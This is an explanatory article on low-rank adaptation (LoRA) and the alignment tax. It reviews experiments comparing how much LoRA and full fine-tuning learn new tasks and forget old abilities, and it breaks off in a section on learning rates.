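# Low-rank adaptation and the alignment tax: learning less and forgetting less

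## Fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and the alignment tax

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. The developer collects a smaller set of examples of some desired behaviour, such as refusals of harmful requests or answers that human raters preferred, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, usually billions, that determine its output) until the model produces that behaviour. This often affects other abilities too, so a model that has learned to refuse may solve fewer mathematics problems or get more facts wrong. In one severe case, reported in *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 91.6% to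 48.8%.

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during alignment training an alignment tax. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. It has a reputation for damaging old abilities less and teaching new ones less completely, a pattern summarised in the title of Biderman, Portes and colleagues' 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. If LoRA spares old abilities only because it teaches less, a developer could get the same result by stopping ordinary fine-tuning early. If it spares them at the same level of new behaviour, it reduces the alignment tax.

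### The alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), which later work such as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits as the first study of it. They described a general worry that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. They tested a mild intervention, comparing scores with and without a prompt, placed before each problem, of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming tasks, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion weights did somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the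 prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear dependence on model size. Context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it, also lowered them slightly. Askell and colleagues added that these results did not show that heavier interventions would leave performance unharmed.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they made OpenAI's InstructGPT from GPT-3. They first trained it on written demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and further training pushed the first model towards answers that the second scored highly. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a given passage), on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible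 continuation) and on translation from French. They gave this as an example of an alignment tax, meaning that the alignment procedure lowers performance on tasks that people may care about. They were concerned partly that few developers would adopt a technique with a high tax, and that unaligned but more capable models would then look attractive.

The definition comes down to a subtraction, which *SAVeR²* (2026) writes out for safety training on reasoning models. Let θ₀ be the weights before alignment, θ the weights after it, and J a score on the ability in question. The tax is then

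$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr).$$

The result of this formula depends on which ability J measures and which model is the starting point θ₀. InstructGPT lost points on DROP while improving on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a method has no single tax. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with the original GPT-3. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first fine-tuned their model on conversations and used the result as θ₀, so their figures exclude any ability lost in that first stage.

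### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, with most of their weights in matrices inside those layers. A weight matrix with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers into a list of d numbers. Full fine-tuning repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability that the model gives to the desired text, then adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. This changes the original matrix W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW can be any d × k matrix.

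This is expensive. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the memory needed for full fine-tuning at 1.2 terabytes, with 350 gigabytes of storage for every finished copy. LoRA was their remedy. It replaces the free ΔW with a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user sets the rank, r, far below d and k. Several later papers swap the letters A and B.

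1. The user freezes W₀, fills A with random numbers and fills B with zeros. The product BA is therefore zero, and the model starts out behaving exactly as it did before.
2. Each input x passes through both branches, and the outputs add up to W₀x + (α/r)BAx. Along the second branch, A squeezes k numbers down to r and B expands them again to d.
3. Training adjusts only A and B. At the very first step only B moves, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and B is still zero.
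4. After training, the user can add (α/r)BA into W₀ and store one matrix of the original size, which runs as fast as the old one. Subtracting the product restores the original model.

Practitioners call the trained pair A and B an adapter. Training an adapter is fairly close to full fine-tuning, at least early on. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as long as A stays near its starting values, LoRA's update is the gradient of the full weight matrix, compressed through A and then expanded again. So LoRA follows much the same training signal as full fine-tuning, with most of the directions filtered out.

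The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can use. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, where the adapted matrices had a full rank of 12,288, they found that an r of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried. If r rises to the full rank and every matrix gets an adapter, LoRA can express roughly anything that full fine-tuning can.

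The constant α sets how strongly the update counts, and dividing it by r keeps the update from growing just because the user picked a larger rank. Hu and colleagues kept α fixed, since changing it has about the same effect as changing the learning rate, the size of each training step. Biderman and colleagues followed a later custom of setting α to 2r, which holds α/r at 2 for every rank. The user also chooses which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only those in the attention part of each layer, where the model relates words to one another. The usual practice now is to adapt the feed-forward part as well.

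A typical matrix in a model with seven billion weights is 4096 by 4096. Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries. With r = 16, LoRA trains 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers in each of B and A, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. This total is proportional to the rank, so r = 256, the highest that Biderman and colleagues used, gives 2,097,152 numbers, or 12.5%.

Once the user has merged the adapter, all 16.8 million entries may differ a lot from their old values, so 0.78% is not the share of the model that changes. LoRA restricts the pattern of the change but not its size.

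### Singular vectors and values

The singular value decomposition is the usual tool for describing such patterns. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each of which it sends to its own output direction and scales by some factor. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and the factors are its singular values. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each direction, where each singular value measures the importance of its piece. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

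A matrix of two by two is enough to see this. Let

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It stretches the horizontal direction by 3 and leaves lengths in the vertical direction as they are, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Now add an update of rank one, ignoring α/r. If B is the column (0, 0.5) and A the row (0, 1), the second singular value rises from 1 to 1.5 and the horizontal direction behaves just as before. But suppose B is the column (2, 2) and A the row (1, −1). This update also has rank one, and the result is

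$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values of about 5.83 and 0.17. The input (1, 0), which used to come out as (3, 0), now comes out as (5, 2). Whatever the rest of the network relied on in the old matrix has gone. Both updates are as low in rank as an update can be, and only one of them is gentle, so a low rank cannot by itself guarantee that old abilities survive.

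LoRA training does not necessarily use all of a high rank. Li and colleagues examined a seven-billion-parameter model after LoRA training on common-sense questions with r = 32, and found that nearly all the strength of the updates lay along a single direction.

LoRA is one of several parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, which train a small share of parameters and freeze the rest. Prompt tuning learns a few artificial input vectors and places them before the user's text, while prefix tuning inserts similar vectors into the attention computation. The older adapter methods add small layers between the existing ones. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Each of these alternatives has some practical drawback. Learned prompts take up room in the model's input, for instance, and Hu and colleagues found that adapter layers slowed a medium-sized GPT-2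 by 20 to 30 per cent when it handled one short input at a time. LoRA avoids both problems because its trained update can be merged into the original weights, which partly explains why Li and colleagues call it the de facto standard. Because LoRA is so widely used, most of the evidence on forgetting concerns it, and the results may not apply to the other methods.

### Learning, forgetting and the frontier

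Biderman and colleagues describe the effects of fine-tuning as learning and forgetting. Learning is improvement on the task or behaviour that the training targets, and forgetting is loss of performance on abilities the model already had. They had programming and mathematics in mind, but the terms fit alignment equally well, with learning as the rise in refusals or in human preference and forgetting as the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues also treat the tax as an ordinary case of forgetting.

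The same fine-tuning method can produce many different models, depending on settings such as training length and step size. The method's learning-forgetting frontier is the set of those models that forget the least at each level of learning. The following table uses invented numbers to show why the frontier matters.

| Invented example | Harmful requests refused | Mathematics score | Points forgotten |
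|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, long run | 95% | 70 | 10 |
| Full fine-tuning, short run | 80% | 76 | 4 |
| LoRA, case A | 80% | 76 | 4 |
| LoRA, case B | 95% | 76 | 4 |

In both cases, comparing LoRA only with the long run shows the tax falling from 10 points to 4. In case A, the short run of full fine-tuning gives the same result as LoRA, so LoRA has lowered the tax only by aligning the model less. In case B, the LoRA model refuses as often as the model from the long run and keeps six more points of mathematics, so only here is the tax smaller for the same alignment. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model which changes less will forget less, and take the real question to be the trade-off between change and forgetting.

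In practice, two frontiers can cross, so that one method is better for light training and the other for thorough training. One frontier may also end before the other. If no LoRA run reaches 95% refusals, the methods can't be compared at that level, and a low tax at 80% doesn't help a developer who needs 95%.

In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues tested two ways to restore the lost scores on SQuAD and DROP. One was to strengthen a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of an earlier version. The other was to mix in training on the kind of text GPT-3 first learned from. Strengthening the penalty reduced reward substantially and never fully restored the scores. Mixing, at one setting, restored both scores with very little loss of reward. Both methods reduce forgetting, so only a comparison at similar reward shows that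 mixing is much better.

### Three tests

To count as a principled way to lower the alignment tax, rather than a convenient way to train less, LoRA should forget less than well-tuned full fine-tuning when both learn the same amount. It should also have a setting that predictably controls the trade-off between learning and forgetting, and an explanation that lets us predict when it will work.

The frontier test depends heavily on well-tuned baselines. A frontier is the best that anyone has found, so a poorly tuned baseline looks worse than it is. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that LoRA and its many variants were far more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that plain LoRA with good settings matched or beat most of the variants designed to improve on it. This suggests that a fair number of published advantages came from differences in tuning.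 Uneven tuning could also bias a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, in either direction, unless the experimenters search the settings of both.

The rank is the natural candidate for a setting that controls forgetting, and Biderman and colleagues describe it as a possible "knob" for moving between more learning and less forgetting. To be useful, it has to have similar effects across tasks and models, so that a developer who raises r from 16 to 64 knows roughly how much more the model will learn and forget. The learning rate, the scaling factor α, the choice of matrices and the length of training also affect the outcome. If the effect of the rank depends heavily on these, there is no special reason to treat it as the setting that controls forgetting.

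The hardest account to supply is one that lets a developer predict, from the model and the training data and before any training, whether a low rank will be enough for the new behaviour and whether it will spare the old ones. This is partly because LoRA was not designed to protect old abilities. Hu and colleagues argued for it on the basis of memory, storage and scores on the new tasks, and their hypothesis of a low intrinsic rank concerns how much change a new task needs. Whether a low-rank change will also avoid the directions on which old abilities depend is a separate question, as the two updates to the small matrix above illustrate.

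## Controlled experiments on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues ran the experiments that shaped this debate. They tested how close LoRA could come to full fine-tuning on two hard subjects, programming and mathematics, and how much general ability the model lost with each method. A survey by He and colleagues cites their finding as further validation that LoRA forgets less, but the results are more mixed and differ a lot between the two subjects.

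### How the experiments worked

Every run started from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights. Biderman and colleagues trained it in two ways for each subject. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of plain text, either Python code or web pages about mathematics. Instruction fine-tuning used much less text, made up of prompts paired with desired responses. The programming data was 73 million tokens of questions and answers from the Magicoder-Evol-Instruct dataset, and the mathematics data was 103 million tokens of worked problems from MetaMathQA. The instruction runs made up to 16 passes, or epochs, through their data.

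For each amount of training, the researchers produced one fully fine-tuned model and three LoRA models, with ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and adapters on all the matrices in every layer. They measured learning with HumanEval, 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, and GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school-level word problems. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

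All three forgetting tests are multiple choice, and the score depends only on which listed option the model assigns the highest probability. This is a narrow measure of what a model retains. A model could get worse at French, at writing a coherent page, or at recalling facts without a list of options, and the average might hardly change. Guessing would score about 33%, which is the practical floor.

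They also searched for a good learning rate for each method, training for two epochs on instruction data. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA was also more sensitive to the choice of rate than full fine-tuning was, and every other rate they tried gave it less than 90% of its best score.

### What each method learned and forgot

The table lists each method's best score on the new task and the general abilities it retained at the end of the longest run, so the two figures sometimes come from different points in training.

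| Training | New task: full | New task: LoRA, r = 256 | Old abilities at the end: full | Old abilities at the end: LoRA, r = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 51.7% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

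In continued pretraining, LoRA never caught up with full fine-tuning. On code, the adapter with r = 256 needed all 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning after four billion. Lower ranks did worse. In mathematics, the r = 16 adapter scored 16.2% on GSM8K after a quarter of a billion tokens and 15.8% after 20 billion, so the additional training produced no measurable gain. The adapter also forgot almost nothing, but this is not much of an advantage given how little it learned.

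LoRA did better in instruction fine-tuning, although on code it needed a high rank to match full fine-tuning. After four epochs, ranks 16 and 64 had reached only 35.8% and 41.7% on HumanEval. In later experiments with other settings, LoRA has come closer to learning as much as full fine-tuning.

The right-hand half of the table shows that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning mainly when the training data is code. After training on code, the two methods end 7 to 10 points apart, and after 16 epochs of programming instructions the fully fine-tuned model was only about eight points above guessing. After training on mathematics, they end within a point of each other. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages consist largely of English sentences, so they differ less from the text that Llama-2 had already learned from.

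Rank roughly controlled how much the models forgot. After eight epochs of code instructions, the models with r = 16, 64 and 256 still answered 64.6%, 58.0% and 55.2% of questions testing old abilities correctly, against 44.6% for full fine-tuning. The size of the effect depends on the data, however. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 lowered the score by over nine points in this case, but by only about three points after 16 epochs of mathematics instructions, so a developer can't tell from someone else's experiment how much more forgetting a higher rank will cause.

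### Four frontiers

The next table compares how much each method forgets for a similar amount of learning, which the table above does not show. It uses scores from Biderman and colleagues' appendix and pairs the useful checkpoints that come closest to equal learning. The first figure in each cell is the score on the new task, and the second is the share of questions testing old abilities that the model still answers correctly.

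| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, r = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 21.8% / 59.9% (4 billion tokens) | 22.4% / 61.7% (20 billion tokens) |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% / 44.6% (8 epochs) | 49.8% / 63.1% (4 epochs) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 22.4% / 62.9% (4 billion tokens) | 20.3% / 62.0% (16 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.1% / 59.9% (2 epochs) | 62.5% / 59.9% (4 epochs) |

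LoRA's best result by far is on the code instructions, where it kept over 18 points more of the old abilities than full fine-tuning at the same HumanEval score. The two models' true coding abilities may differ, however, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and each score has a standard error of about four points. The match also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word. LoRA matched full fine-tuning at the low temperature used for the table, but at a higher one, full fine-tuning did better on single attempts when both models had trained for four epochs. Still, the fully fine-tuned model had already dropped to 59.5% on the old abilities after its first epoch, below the 63.1% that LoRA kept after its fourth. No fully fine-tuned model in that series, however short its training, comes near the LoRA frontier.

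On code pretraining, LoRA also has the better frontier by a couple of points, but it needs five times as much training to get there. Its highest HumanEval score on that frontier is 22.4%, so it isn't an option for a developer who wants 26%.

Continued pretraining on mathematics gave the opposite result. After four billion tokens, the fully fine-tuned model had learned more and forgotten less than the best LoRA model did at any point. It then gained another seven points on GSM8K while losing only about one point on its old abilities. For fine-tuning on mathematics instructions, the two methods are close. Biderman and colleagues prefer full fine-tuning there, and it learns slightly more for the same amount of forgetting. The LoRA adapter with r = 64 is still a reasonable alternative, scoring 62.4% on GSM8K and 60.8% on the old abilities.

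LoRA has the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting for code, while full fine-tuning has the better one for mathematics. Biderman and colleagues say it is difficult to conclude that the methods differ fundamentally in this tradeoff. Their title, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", describes how much each method tends to learn and forget overall. It doesn't mean that LoRA forgets less for a given amount of learning, a claim the mathematics results contradict.

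### Other restraints, and the variety of answers

LoRA can also be seen as a form of regularization, and Biderman and colleagues compared it with two older methods, weight decay and attention dropout, on the code instruction data. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly throughout training, and attention dropout randomly disables parts of the attention computation. Models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as with full fine-tuning alone, except that weight decay began to do harm in the longer runs. LoRA with r = 256 learned as much as any of them and forgot less.

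This shows that LoRA's effect on code is more than generic regularisation, but the comparison is not very demanding. The two techniques LoRA was compared with are designed to prevent overfitting, and neither pulls the model back towards its original weights or behaviour. Biderman and colleagues mention replaying some of the original training text as the common remedy for forgetting, but they did not include it in the comparison.

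Biderman and colleagues also measured how varied the models' answers were by drawing 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counting the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the original model, among both correct and incorrect ones, and LoRA fell in between. They acknowledge that the count is crude, since it treats two programs that differ only in a variable name as distinct. The result matters for alignment because RLHF also tends to narrow a model's range of answers. Earlier work had suggested that LoRA could replace RLHF's KL penalty.

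### A chat mixture

Training a model on code or mathematics differs from aligning it. Teaching a seven-billion-parameter model to program adds a skill it largely lacks, while teaching it to answer politely or to refuse is more a matter of choosing among things it can already write. In the experiment closest to ordinary assistant training, Biderman and colleagues trained for two, four and six epochs on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 samples that includes conversations, science questions, code and step-by-step reasoning.

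Here even a low rank was enough for conversation. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades replies to 80 two-turn conversations, the original model scored 2.74, and every fine-tuned model scored between 5.6 and 6.0, with no reliable difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, all of them scored between 49% and 51%. A low rank did somewhat worse only on GSM8K, where the adapter with r = 16 peaked at 28.0%, compared with 32.4% for full fine-tuning and 33.5% for the adapter with r = 256.

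After six epochs, forgetting was again lowest at low rank and highest with full fine-tuning, with 65.7% of old-ability questions correct for r = 16, 62.9% for r = 256 and 62.1% for full fine-tuning. But after two epochs, full fine-tuning had kept 66.0%, slightly more than any of the adapters, and had already learned about as much as it ever would. If a developer had stopped there, LoRA would have had no forgetting to prevent. This result is quite close to the deflationary reading of LoRA, that short full fine-tuning achieves the same result, and it comes from the dataset that most resembles alignment training.

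### One line for every rank

A few months before Biderman and colleagues, Kalajdzievski (2024) asked more directly, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, whether training fewer parameters lets a model avoid forgetting. He trained LoRA adapters for the chat version of Llama-2-7B at six ranks from 8 to 256. One set of runs used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other used 100 news articles from September 2023, which were too recent for the model to have seen.

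His measure of forgetting compares the fine-tuned model with the original model rather than with the right answers. For each position in a set of encyclopedia articles, he took the word that the original model would have predicted and measured how little probability the fine-tuned model gave it. Accuracy can miss this kind of change. In one run, the model's accuracy on ARC fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, which looks like almost no forgetting, yet it gave the same answer as the original model on only 67.2% of the questions. It now got some questions wrong that it used to get right, and others right that it used to get wrong. Biderman and colleagues' averages could hide the same thing. A user who cares only about the success rate may not mind, but a developer who has tested the old model's answers one by one has to test them again.

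Write F for this measure of forgetting and L for the loss on the new data, which falls as the model learns. Kalajdzievski found that

$$F \approx s - c\,L$$

where c is about 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles. Each reduction of 0.1 in the loss therefore adds about 0.17 or 0.11 to forgetting. This line accounts for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news, with all the ranks plotted together. A higher rank or a longer run moves the model further along the line, and a lower rank or an earlier stop moves it back. Neither takes it off the line.

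He also fitted forgetting directly to the number of trained parameters P and the number of training steps N:

$$F(P,N) \approx F_{\max} - k\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{u} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{v}\right]^{w}$$

The other letters are positive constants that he estimated for each dataset. As P or N grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards its ceiling, quickly at first and then more slowly. This version fits slightly better than the straight line. A developer could use the law to predict how rank affects forgetting, but lowering the rank to reduce forgetting also reduces learning.

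Full fine-tuning fell on the same curves, as did LoRA with a rank of 2,500, which trains almost as many parameters and behaved very similarly. Training only the top three layers caused more forgetting than the line predicts, as did IA3, a method that trains about a million parameters. Across these additional runs, the straight line explained only 18.5% of the variation, compared with 87.1% for the formula with P and N. The line therefore holds for LoRA across ranks but not for every training method, and full fine-tuning showed no sign of forgetting more than the line predicts.

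This is hard to reconcile with the 18-point advantage on code instructions, but the two experiments differ. Kalajdzievski used one model, trained for only 260 steps of 32 examples each, and measured learning by loss rather than by whether programs worked. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) studies similar laws but only for full fine-tuning, and leaves parameter-efficient methods for future work.

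Kalajdzievski's last test concerns alignment itself. He gave 50 harmful instructions to the original chat model and to fine-tuned models with the smallest adapter, r = 8. The original model refused 32. The model trained on news articles refused 24, a quarter fewer, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16, half as many, although neither dataset was designed to reduce refusals. The sample is small and he judged the answers by hand, but even the lowest rank he tested, which forgot least, did not prevent the loss of some safety training.

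### More than one learning rate

Biderman and colleagues chose learning rates by their scores on the new task. That is sensible in a study of learning, but a model trained at a lower rate might learn nearly as much and forget much less, and would then belong on the learning-forgetting frontier. On code instructions, their best rate for full fine-tuning was 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the best rate on mathematics, and two other rates did at least 90% as well.

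LoRA's learning rate was also closer to that of full fine-tuning in the two comparisons that LoRA won than in the two that it lost. In code pretraining both methods ran at 1 × 10⁻⁵, even though LoRA usually needs a much higher rate. On code instructions the r = 256 adapter ran at about twice the best rate for full fine-tuning. In mathematics the ratio was four for pretraining and five for instructions. With four datasets this pattern could easily be a coincidence, but it warrants another experiment.

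In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by training Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA for one epoch, with a range of learning rates for each method. They then drew the frontier between learning and forgetting through all the resulting models. Full fine-tuning with AdamW gave a better trade-off than LoRA. AdamW was also the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) used to train the original model. They repeated the comparison with GPT-2 small on mathematics, code and general instructions. For every LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much.

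They also reproduced the older result that LoRA learns less and forgets less, by keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned best. They argue that the two findings are compatible because full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. Within LoRA, higher ranks generally gave better tradeoffs between learning and forgetting, which does not fit well with the idea that a low rank itself protects old abilities.

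This is the best evidence so far that LoRA forgets less because it trains the model less, but it doesn't overturn LoRA's strongest result, the 18-point gap on code instructions. The seven-billion-parameter test covers only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better. For code, Liu and colleagues used a far smaller model and measured loss rather than whether the generated programs worked. The code gap still needs a test with several learning rates on a model of the original size. A difference in optimisers probably doesn't explain it. Biderman and colleagues used LionW, but Liu and colleagues place Lion in the same family as AdamW and recommend either for models like Llama-2.

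The learning rate also affects forgetting outside code and mathematics. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that four one-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, kept more of their original abilities at lower learning rates. Any difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning at a single learning rate may therefore be due to the rate rather than the method.

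One set of results does not fit well with this explanation. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite photographs, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% on the new task and kept 41.2% of its accuracy on a set of everyday images, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Across the four learning rates tested, full fine-tuning kept between 3.7% and 55.0%, so even at the lowest rate it was far behind LoRA. A still lower rate might have closed the gap, and an image model may behave differently from a language model.

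### Newer models and other tasks

Tests on language models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023, are fewer and less complete. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code with six parameter-efficient methods. They tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated every run with three random seeds. Plain LoRA most consistently limited forgetting while staying competitive on the new task. DoRA, a variant that learns the size and direction of the weights separately, usually scored a little higher on the task and forgot somewhat more. The results support choosing LoRA over the other five methods, but they don't show whether it beats full fine-tuning, which was not tested.

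They also checked how carefully researchers in this field compare methods. Of 64 papers that introduced such methods, only nine documented repeated runs of both the new method and its main rival, and only seven documented using separate validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three options. Biderman and colleagues' sweeps look thorough by comparison.

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in forgetting less has sometimes vanished on other language tasks. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the two methods for teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts, with r = 16 for the adapter. On MMLU questions, both methods learned 168 items, while full fine-tuning forgot 188 and LoRA forgot 176. On medical questions, LoRA learned two more items than full fine-tuning and forgot 22 more. Few comparisons match the two methods so closely on learning, but the setting is narrow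 because both methods used the same low learning rate and the adapters covered only the attention matrices.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for a small text-classification model that learned several tasks one after another. Average forgetting was 2.6% with adapters in every layer and 2.9% with adapters in only the last layer. Forgetting also fell sharply in ordinary fine-tuning once about 95% of the weights were frozen, which suggests that much of the protection comes from freezing weights and little from the low rank. Despite its forgetting, the fully fine-tuned model finished with higher average accuracy across all the tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%.

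*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. Models trained on translation forgot about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, even with adapters on all the attention and linear layers. The proposed explanation is that the original models could already translate well, so training did not have to change them much, whereas code requires a larger change. Biderman and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since LoRA's advantage was large on code and small or absent on mathematical text full of ordinary English. It remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varied the size of the required change while holding the rest fixed. If it is right, LoRA should help least where alignment training only brings out behaviour the model already has, and most where training has to change the model's behaviour substantially.

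## Experiments on how much an adapter can learn

The most thorough test of whether LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They found that LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps, as long as the dataset isn't too large for the adapter and the user gets a few settings right. Under those conditions, a developer who uses LoRA to protect old abilities may not have to accept weaker alignment in return.

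### Rank and the size of the dataset

Schulman and his colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They searched for the best learning rate in every condition, so a badly chosen rate should not explain why either method did worse. The main supervised runs made one pass through Tulu3, a collection of instructions and responses, or through part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. The researchers measured learning by log loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the desired text. Log loss produces smoother curves than test scores do, but it doesn't directly show whether a program runs or a model keeps refusing a request.

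Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same curve. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, then kept learning but more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. With a one-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which may be random variation.

Thinking Machines attribute the slowdown to the adapter's capacity, the amount of information its parameters can store. Earlier work on synthetic data found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token, so memorising a dataset takes roughly one bit per token at most, and learning its general patterns should take less. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of the company's training service, turns this into a rule of thumb that an adapter should have at least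 as many parameters as the training responses have tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter covering every matrix has a little under 3 million parameters per unit of rank, so at the service's default of r = 32 it should handle nearly 90 million response tokens.

Two smaller replications fit the general pattern. Baseten (2025), a company that sells computing for AI models, trained adapters to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while those of rank 8 and above kept up. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B with 6,400 examples.

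The rule of thumb is very rough, though. On Llama-2-7B, an adapter with r = 64 has about 160 million parameters, more than twice the number of tokens in Biderman and colleagues' code instructions. Yet after four epochs it still scored well below the adapter with r = 256. The gap might have looked smaller in log loss, since a program with one wrong word usually fails its tests.

### Which layers, and how large a batch

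An adapter can also learn poorly because it is applied to the wrong layers. Thinking Machines compared an attention-only adapter (r = 256, 250 million parameters) with a feed-forward-only adapter (r = 128, 240 million parameters). The attention-only adapter learned clearly less, despite being slightly larger. Adapting both kinds of layer did no better than adapting the feed-forward layers alone. A likely reason is that most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward layers, so these have the most influence on how the model responds to a small amount of training. If a study adapts only attention, as Hu and colleagues originally did, LoRA may therefore learn less for reasons that have little to do with rank.

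LoRA also copes less well than full fine-tuning with large batches. A batch is the group of examples processed before each change to the weights. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's disadvantage grew with the batch size, and a higher rank didn't help. Thinking Machines suspect the product BA is harder to optimise than a single full matrix. This may not matter much in practice, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

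Moderate batch sizes don't seem to hurt LoRA's performance if the learning rate is tuned to them. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with batches of 16, 64 and 128. LoRA's best score was between 20.0% and 20.5% in all three cases, but the learning rate that produced it rose about fivefold from the smallest batch to the largest. Very large batches did lower the best score.

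### Ten times the learning rate

The tenfold difference in best learning rates that Biderman and colleagues found also appeared in these experiments, for both supervised and reinforcement learning. From tests on 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines estimated the factor at 9.8 and found no sign that it depends on model size. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, the best factor may be closer to 15. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and a short run spends much of its time in this slow phase.

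The company could not explain the factor of ten. When it tried to derive the factor, it got the model's hidden size (the length of the list of numbers passed between layers) divided by 2α. With a hidden size of 4,096 and the α of 32 that the company used, the factor would be 64.

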